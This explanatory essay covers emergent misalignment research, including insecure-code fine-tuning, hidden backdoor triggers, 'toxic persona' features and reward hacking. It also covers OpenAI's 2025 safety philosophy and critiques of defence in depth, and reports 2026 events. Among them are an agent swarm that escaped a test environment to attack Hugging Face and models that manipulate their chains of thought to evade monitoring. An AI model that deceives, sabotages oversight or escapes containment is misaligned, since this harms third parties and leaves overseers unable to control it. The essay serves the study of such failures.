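The misalignment disappeared when secure code replaced the insecure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. It also disappeared when the code was still insecure but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaws alone did not cause it either. The misalignment seemed to depend on the assistant harming a user who hadn't asked for flawed code.

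They also compared the model with a jailbroken one that they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. If insecure code only weakened a model's refusals, the two should behave alike. Evans said in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests and that the two models differed on several other tests. But this control is weaker than it looks, because the gap in malicious answers depends heavily on the eight selected questions. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* noted that on the 48 questions, the jailbroken model scored 5.2% and the insecure-code model 5.7%.

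Next, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a hidden trigger. The model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so fine-tuning had not simply damaged it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Finally, they ran an experiment without code. They told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences. These contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, but only when the questions were in a format similar to the training data.

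### Three explanations

Colin Fraser, one of the people Mowshowitz quoted, suggested that fine-tuning had reversed GPT-4o's earlier training. OpenAI had taught the model to write secure code and not to recommend overdoses, so teaching it to break one rule might teach it to break the rest. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, likewise thought the model was inverting specific prohibitions, not evil in any deep way. If they were right, a base model should not show the effect, because it has no prohibitions to invert, and training a model to break a morally neutral rule should also cause it. To test this idea, Mowshowitz proposed teaching a model during post-training that "Shibboleth" is a swear word, fine-tuning it on malicious code, and seeing whether it starts saying Shibboleth.

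Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thought the model was switching characters. A base model learns to imitate every sort of person who appears in its training text, and post-training makes it play one of them, the helpful assistant. Training on insecure code then suggests that someone else is speaking, and the model plays a stock villain. If so, base models should show the effect, since they have already learned to imitate villains.

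Mowshowitz's explanation was antinormativity, which means doing what seems wrong because it seems wrong. He thinks people do this all the time. Members of a group embrace cruelty or absurd beliefs to prove their loyalty, and a person who reaches a goal by foul means shows that he cares only about the goal. Ben Hoffman, whom he quoted, added that we use the same words of disapproval for bad code and bad conduct, so a model trained on our writing could learn to connect them. This explanation predicts that the model would imitate many kinds of villain, and do so in a showy way. Mowshowitz noticed that the model's lies weren't part of any plan, and he thought it lied because lying is bad.

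Two of the controls mattered most to Mowshowitz's case. OpenAI had presumably never trained GPT-4o to avoid the number 666, so it was hard to explain the numbers result as the model inverting a prohibition, though Fraser wondered whether OpenAI had. In the classroom version, the model writes the same flawed code for a good reason, so there is nothing antinormative for it to generalise. Mowshowitz added that GPT-4o had also learned many morally neutral habits in post-training, such as acting as an assistant, and these did not seem to reverse.

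Both controls now look less decisive. The numbers came from a model instructed to be evil, and they may have conveyed more than the bad associations of 666. In the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, the engineer Dorothea Kolossa describes a later experiment from Evans's group in which one model picked up another's fondness for owls by training on its number sequences. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after training on the classroom data, but only showed it when a question mentioned educational purposes, which the original test questions never did.

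The base-model test could distinguish the inversion theory from the other two, and Mowshowitz called it "definitely the top priority". He had asked the chatbot Claude, which estimated an 85% chance that a base model would show the effect.

### What later experiments say about the cause

By April 2025 Evans had found that base models became misaligned too, and more so than finished assistants tested in the same way. The researchers had to format their questions as coding tasks, because otherwise the base models answered everything with code. Later versions of the paper, including the one *Nature* published in 2026, contain this result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had been through post-training but had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned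 this version about as much as it misaligned the ordinary one.

This is strong evidence against Fraser and Shear, although the base-model effect is not very reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models twice with different random seeds, and two base models showed significant misalignment in only one of their two runs. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, as the inversion theory predicts, but Schreiber and Goldstein warn that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

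Wang and colleagues then looked inside the model for the cause of the misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, and tested the effect of artificially strengthening each one. They identified the ten that controlled misalignment most effectively. Strengthening one of these, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o produce malicious responses, and weakening it made the misaligned versions aligned again. When they rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models' chains of thought sometimes named a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

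Roon's account fits these findings well, but Mowshowitz's has some support too. He had expected "a Parliament of Waluigis and cartoon villains" (Waluigi is the wicked counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi) rather than a single character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that the three strongest features in one of Google's Gemma models each produced a different misaligned character: a megalomaniac who wanted the world's worship, a moraliser about gender roles and a political agitator. Most of the harmful features they found involved seeking power and treating ethics as an obstacle.

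Neither account explains a later result from Vetter and colleagues, who searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably misalign a model, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. The researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal representation. The farther away a prompt was, the less malicious the answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When they changed the format of the training data but kept its content, misalignment fell by about half on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and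 colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

They also compared the internal changes that accompanied misalignment after different kinds of training. In the open model Olmo, the direction of change from training on bad medical advice had almost no similarity to the direction from training on insecure code (a cosine similarity of −0.04, where 1 would mean identical). If both kinds of training flipped one general switch from good to bad, the directions should match. Antinormativity is therefore more useful for describing how the answers sound than for explaining the mechanism. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues still called the cause contested, because researchers had tested the rival theories on different models and data.

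### Good news or bad news

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, but he called the result "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". He reasoned that if teaching a model to write bad code makes it bad in other ways, then its good qualities must be linked, and developers who change one will change the others. He thought this might keep AI systems usable up to a higher level of ability, perhaps long enough to get more biotechnology out of them. He still thought a superintelligence would eventually reflect on itself, work out where its goals led and decide to kill everyone.

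Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that developers already knew training could generalise widely in good ways, as when a model is trained to follow instructions. The new finding for him was that a model could also generalise badly, in a way almost nobody had foreseen. It made him think that the long first stage of training, which produces the base model, determines more of a model's final values than he had assumed, so mistakes would be harder to correct. Mowshowitz answered that values fixed so early might also be more robust if developers got them right, and that nobody was seriously trying to do so yet.

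He placed himself in the "good news" camp, with reservations. He thinks humanity is most likely to survive by building AI systems with good character that then help build better ones, and the paper suggested that a model can learn a generally good character. But the model learns what people commonly regard as good, and he thinks people are often wrong about this. For example, he considers trade and profit good, while most people's moral intuitions count them as bad.

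The tangling turned out to be real, at least within related tasks. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to make a model that gave bad medical advice and was otherwise normal. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To prevent this they had to add a penalty whenever the model's answers outside medicine drifted from the original's:

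$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the drift and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With a large enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. This narrow solution fitted the medical data less well than the general one, and small random changes to its parameters damaged it more. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned.

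In the discussion under their post, the researchers suggested a reason. A model that gives bad answers only to medical questions has to distinguish those questions from others, and a confident mistake sharply increases the training loss. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 95% to the bad answer it is trained to give on every question. Its average loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. A second model assigns 99% on ninety-nine questions but misclassifies the hundredth as non-medical and assigns 1%. Its average loss is higher, about 0.056, despite doing better on ninety-nine questions. A model that gives bad answers to all questions avoids this mistake because it doesn't need to classify them. The researchers had not yet tested this idea.

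Yudkowsky's optimism also requires that good behaviour spread as easily as bad, and the evidence for that is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models then passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

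Mowshowitz worried most about open models. He wrote that a company releasing one may in effect also be releasing its "Actually Evil" version, because somebody will make that version, either by accident or on purpose, for fun or out of malice. This extends his argument about r1 that nobody can recall published weights. It adds little about deliberate misuse, because bad actors could already fine-tune a model to misbehave however they liked, as Paul Röttger of Oxford told the Science Media Centre. Röttger also said that training on harmless data almost never causes emergent misalignment by accident.

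Reward hacking is the accidental cause to worry about, because developers don't choose it. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. Wang and colleagues saw a milder result from cheating on real coding tasks, with more deception and sabotage of oversight but no general malice. As a remedy, Anthropic has told the model during training that the cheating is allowed, which resembles the classroom control. Dubiński and colleagues tested this technique in smaller experiments and found that it, too, could leave misalignment that appeared in response to particular prompts.

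Yudkowsky later became less enthusiastic about the finding. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, calls it a minor positive update. The page argues that any "goodness" direction in a model probably differs from real goodness, and that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it.

### Does the effect grow with capability?

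Mowshowitz expected stronger models to show more emergent misalignment at first, because they would more quickly recognise what malicious code has in common with other malice. He expected the effect to peak and then shrink as models improved further, because a very capable model would infer that the training concerned only code and keep its behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

OpenAI's models fit the first half. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless someone asked it for code, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a little, GPT-4o showed more, and GPT-4.1 showed the most. Schreiber and Goldstein tested twelve open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Across these twelve models and GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found emergent misalignment in four large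 models, including one with 397 billion parameters.

But the effect also occurs in small models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The researchers produced the effect in all nine models they tried, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, and found only a weak tendency for larger models to be more misaligned.

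The same critic who questioned the jailbreak comparison objected that this made the task easier, because bad medical advice is closer to bad life advice than code is to murder, and the strong results came from the shorter step. The researchers replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is still a long way from telling a woman to kill her husband. They also reported that 90% of the sports model's misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. That answers the objection that the model was repeating its training data, but the critic had a point about distance, and Li and colleagues have since measured how much it matters.

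Comparisons between models are also shaky because, according to Domingues and colleagues, most studies still use a handful of questions and a single score. They say the score shifts with the judge and the cut-off, and that a model that has lost ability can be scored as malicious. Using their own benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour can misbehave in quite different ways.

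Schreiber and Goldstein also disagree with Evans about when misalignment appears. They found that it appeared late in training, so in five of seven cases a developer could stop early, keep at least 90% of the coding skill and avoid the problem. Evans had seen it rise gradually from early on. Both may be right, since Evans tracked small changes in probability, while Schreiber and Goldstein waited for a statistically significant difference.

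Nobody in these studies observed the later decline that Mowshowitz predicted, but they did not test the most capable models of late 2026 either.

His prediction also shaped his view of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could in principle pursue almost any goal. Yo Shavit thought the paper showed again how poorly the thesis describes reality, since a model's skills and values had moved together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the thesis's proponents had only meant to rebut people who thought a clever enough AI would discover morality and obey it. Mowshowitz called the thesis "technically true but not that useful" for current models, because odd combinations of preferences are hard to train, but he expected it to become more useful as models grew more deliberate.

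Odd combinations of behavior have proved easier to produce than he thought. The model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally had 14 billion parameters, though training it required a special penalty. Dubiński and colleagues needed only the right mixture of data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

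## GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's statement on safety, March 2025

On 27 February 2025, days after the emergent misalignment paper appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the largest model it had trained. OpenAI had put the extra computing power mainly into the base model, and GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, as 62.5%, against 47% for o1. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest it scored 36.7%, against 87.3% for the small reasoning model o3-mini. It was slow and cost $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output.

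OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 63% of professional queries. The Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, converts a win rate like this into a gap in points:

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.63}{0.37} \approx 92$$

Testers preferred GPT-4.5 about 57% of the time on the other two kinds of query, a gap of about 49 Elo points. The original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 70 to 30, or 147 Elo points.

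In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had made a different kind of model, with better taste, wider knowledge and a feel for context, to use alongside reasoning models. A blind comparison by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, weakened the claim about taste. Karpathy posted answers by GPT-4.5 and an older model to five prompts, and the public preferred the older model's answer on four. Mowshowitz preferred it on three, choosing GPT-4.5 no more often than he would have by guessing, and called the result "super disappointing". In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Nathan Lambert suggested that the older model had probably learned from GPT-4.5's outputs and was easier to refine because it was smaller.

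OpenAI (2025) wrote in the safety report released with GPT-4.5 that the model "is not a frontier model", because it did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI soon deleted the sentence. Mowshowitz accepted that the model posed no significant new risk, but some of OpenAI's safety commitments covered only frontier models, and he didn't want the company to decide case by case which models counted. He asked it to include any model trained with more computation than its predecessors. OpenAI had a point that danger depends on ability, not size. But if Mowshowitz was right about v3 and r1, inexpensive reasoning training could turn a large model into a more capable one that nobody has tested.

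OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025 and recommended GPT-4.1 instead, though VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* (2025) reported that ChatGPT users could still choose GPT-4.5.

The forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo both pushed back their expected dates for advanced AI after GPT-4.5's release. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, partly because larger base models seemed to be bringing smaller gains. Both later moved their dates earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, all the forecasters expected that by some point in 2027 a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, unless the industry deliberately slowed down. GPT-4.5 had been a poor guide because it tested only one way of improving models.

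### OpenAI's continuous view

In March OpenAI explained its approach to safety in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. That was why it at first held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, treating a weak system with great caution as practice for handling dangerous ones.

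OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and held that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. Its policy, which it called iterative deployment, was therefore to release each model, study how people use and misuse it, and give society time to adapt. It concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI sorted the possible failures into three kinds. Human misuse includes scams, censorship and attacks on a new scale. Misaligned AI acts against human values, instructions or intent, and may undermine human control. Societal disruption includes inequality, social tension and the chance that authoritarian governments will pull ahead. The worst outcome it mentioned was "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

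It then gave five principles:

- **Embracing uncertainty:** learn about safety from experiments and released models, not from theory alone.
- **Defence in depth:** stack safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail.
- **Methods that scale:** look for safety techniques that work better as models become more capable.
- **Human control:** give people ways to express what they want, supervise AI systems and switch them off.
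- **Community effort:** publish safety research, fund outside work and support expertise in government.

OpenAI said that if a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

### Three assumptions

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's statement was mostly very good and wanted the other big companies to write their own. But in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he argued that it depended on three bad assumptions.

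One assumption Mowshowitz questioned was that AI can remain a "mere tool" that does what people direct it to do. He granted that this might be technically possible but didn't believe people would keep it that way. An AI that waits for human approval is less useful than one that doesn't, so competitors will remove the human as soon as the human adds nothing. OpenAI's best reply is in its section on human control, which proposes remote monitoring, containment and fail-safes so that people can still intervene. That section plans for systems that copy themselves, work together or change their own objectives, so OpenAI was not assuming that AI is a tool by nature. But somebody has to be willing to use a fail-safe, and a company that would lose business by switching off its AI has a strong reason not to.

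Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI took for granted what he calls "economic normal", a world in which people keep their property and basic rights, savings still buy things, and water and oxygen remain affordable. OpenAI had predicted that the world after AGI would differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. He answered that the 1500s were economically normal too. He gave little separate argument for expecting worse, relying mostly on his doubt that AI will remain a tool. If AI systems outcompete people at everything, people may have no way to earn a living or defend what they own. OpenAI can fairly reply that it called the future hard to predict and never promised that property would survive. Still, the social problems it listed all assume a society run by humans.

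OpenAI explicitly stated its third assumption, that progress is continuous. Mowshowitz thought there had already been several jumps, including GPT-4 and o1. He was more worried about future jumps, in which greater AI ability would make safety methods stop working and failures more dangerous at the same time.

Smooth improvement can produce a jump of this kind. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a mistake in any one ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 12% of jobs unaided, so its owner has to supervise it. At 99% per step it completes 82%, and the owner may decide that supervision is no longer worth the effort. Mowshowitz made a similar point when he said that removing the last necessary human from a process is "a really big deal".

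Mowshowitz also drew a different lesson from GPT-2. Critics had demanded that OpenAI publish the full model immediately, when nobody knew what people would do with it. People turned out to do nothing much with it, but OpenAI learned this while it could still switch the model off. He feared that a company embarrassed by being too careful once would react too late the next time.

OpenAI had partly anticipated this. It warned against assuming "alignment by default" and wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The emergent misalignment paper also supports OpenAI's preference for experiment over theory, since outside researchers found the effect by accident in a model it had released.

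Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, on the condition that companies used it partly to "figure out when to stop". He thought OpenAI's motive was mainly commercial and that the safety case just happened to match the business case. He added that a release does more than teach its developer about safety. ChatGPT, for instance, set off a rush of investment in AI, which would have mattered whether or not progress was continuous.

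### Handing over control

Mowshowitz most wanted OpenAI to add the danger from his r1 post, that people who hand their decisions to AI will outcompete those who don't. This can happen without misuse or misalignment. If a company lets an AI negotiate with its suppliers because the AI gets better prices, its rivals have to do the same. Before long the negotiations are too fast and complicated for any manager to follow, and a company that puts people back in charge loses money. People control less than they did before, even though every AI has done what its owner wanted and every owner has made a sensible decision.

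Mowshowitz was worried about humans losing power altogether. He conceded that "societal disruption" technically covers this, but OpenAI's examples were about the wrong humans gaining power.

One objection is that people have always delegated work to machines and institutions, and have usually fixed the problems afterwards. Mowshowitz called this a fortunate fact about the past that depended on what humans and their technologies were like, and on people still being able to change course. He therefore thought humanity needed some way to coordinate, and he welcomed OpenAI's statement that many solutions would require "complex coordination and shared responsibility".

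### Safeguards that fail together

Mowshowitz's most precise criticism concerned defence in depth. He considered safety training and four further layers: testing, safeguards that operate while the model runs, monitoring, and investigation with enforcement. Suppose each of the five fails 10% of the time. The chance that they all fail depends on how closely the failures are related:

| How the five layers fail | Chance that all fail |
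|---|---|
| Independently | $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000 |
| As if there were two independent layers | $0.1^2$, or 1 in 100 |
| Always together | 1 in 10 |

He thought the middle row was about the best anyone could hope for in a crisis. A model clever enough to hide its failed safety training from testers can use much the same skills to avoid monitors and investigators, so the later layers amount to "one effective 'reroll'" rather than four.

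The optimistic calculation would be far too low if even a rare common cause could make every layer fail. If one model in a thousand could defeat every layer, the failure rate would be at least one in a thousand, a hundred times the figure for independent layers. Adding more layers that the same model could defeat would not lower that minimum.

Defence in depth still works well against many ordinary problems. For example, a user who tricks a model into answering a forbidden question can still be caught by the team that looks for suspicious accounts. Mowshowitz agreed that companies should build layers of defence, but he didn't want them to multiply the layers' probabilities of failure as if the failures were independent.

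He had a related doubt about methods that scale. Many current techniques amount to asking the model to work out what its developers meant, and a smarter model does this better. He expected that to continue for a while, but predicted disaster if a far more capable system applied a fixed set of rules, even in their intended spirit, to situations very unlike those its developers had in mind.

### MIRI's harsher reply

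The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a less friendly response in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* challenges the word "continuous". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data, and a trend can be very fast. OpenAI expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. The response argues that predicting such an upheaval would not make it manageable.

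This objection is stronger than Mowshowitz's in one respect, because it doesn't require sudden jumps. Even if OpenAI is right that progress is gradual, it still has to show that people can learn from each model quickly enough to make the next one safe.

The reply also compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with advertisements by the tobacco industry in 1954 and Mobil in 1997, which treated gaps in the science as a reason to play down the harm. It accuses OpenAI of leaving out its earlier doubts. In 2023 the company had written that its alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". The 2025 document also recommended secure containment without mentioning that Altman had doubted in 2015 that isolated computers and outside code reviews would prevent anything except accidents.

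OpenAI hoped to use more intelligent AI to align superintelligence and admitted that this was "not yet proven". MIRI's writer answered that nobody knows how to build an AI that will reliably try to solve alignment, or whether an AI able to solve it would already be able to cause a catastrophe. The writer concluded that OpenAI should stop racing and prove its plan safe before continuing. Mowshowitz shared most of these fears but thought that releasing the models of early 2025 did more good than harm.

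### OpenAI in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing much of the work of building AI. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). People still set the priorities and decided which models to train and release. A person also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

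OpenAI could cite these figures as proof that people were still in control. But the amount of work AI did with little supervision was growing fast, as Mowshowitz had expected.

Some evidence also counts against OpenAI's view that AI progress is continuous. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% in even their most aggressive model. By the forecasters' definition, this looks like a break from the trend, though a modest one. METR's range for the total speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

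Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training, which is roughly what Mowshowitz had wanted iterative deployment to achieve, although the warning came through harm to another company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that monitoring chains of thought was becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate their chains of thought, and they can complete some complex tasks without writing one. The models' growing ability was weakening one of the main layers of defence. This supports part of Mowshowitz's argument about correlated failure, but doesn't show that the other layers would fail at the same time.

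OpenAI's leaders had also changed their minds about speed. After r1, Altman had promised to bring releases forward. On 12 September 2026, he backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Pachocki had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees that describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz had said this pressure would defeat OpenAI's plans for human control. Pachocki also said one reason to hurry was that the world would need smarter AI to defend itself against dangerous AI.

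On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it was vastly beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Mowshowitz had argued in 2025 that, because of competition, solving alignment would not be enough to keep humans in control. Altman and Brockman stressed the gap in intelligence, but they too wanted shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind.

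They proposed limits that would change over time on how much smarter than people AI may become, and proof of adequate safeguards before each major increase in ability. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) that the proposal gave governments no role and offered few details.

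OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what a model gains from a chain of thought. It would probably have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3-mini, even though o3-mini scored more than twice as high on the mathematics contest.
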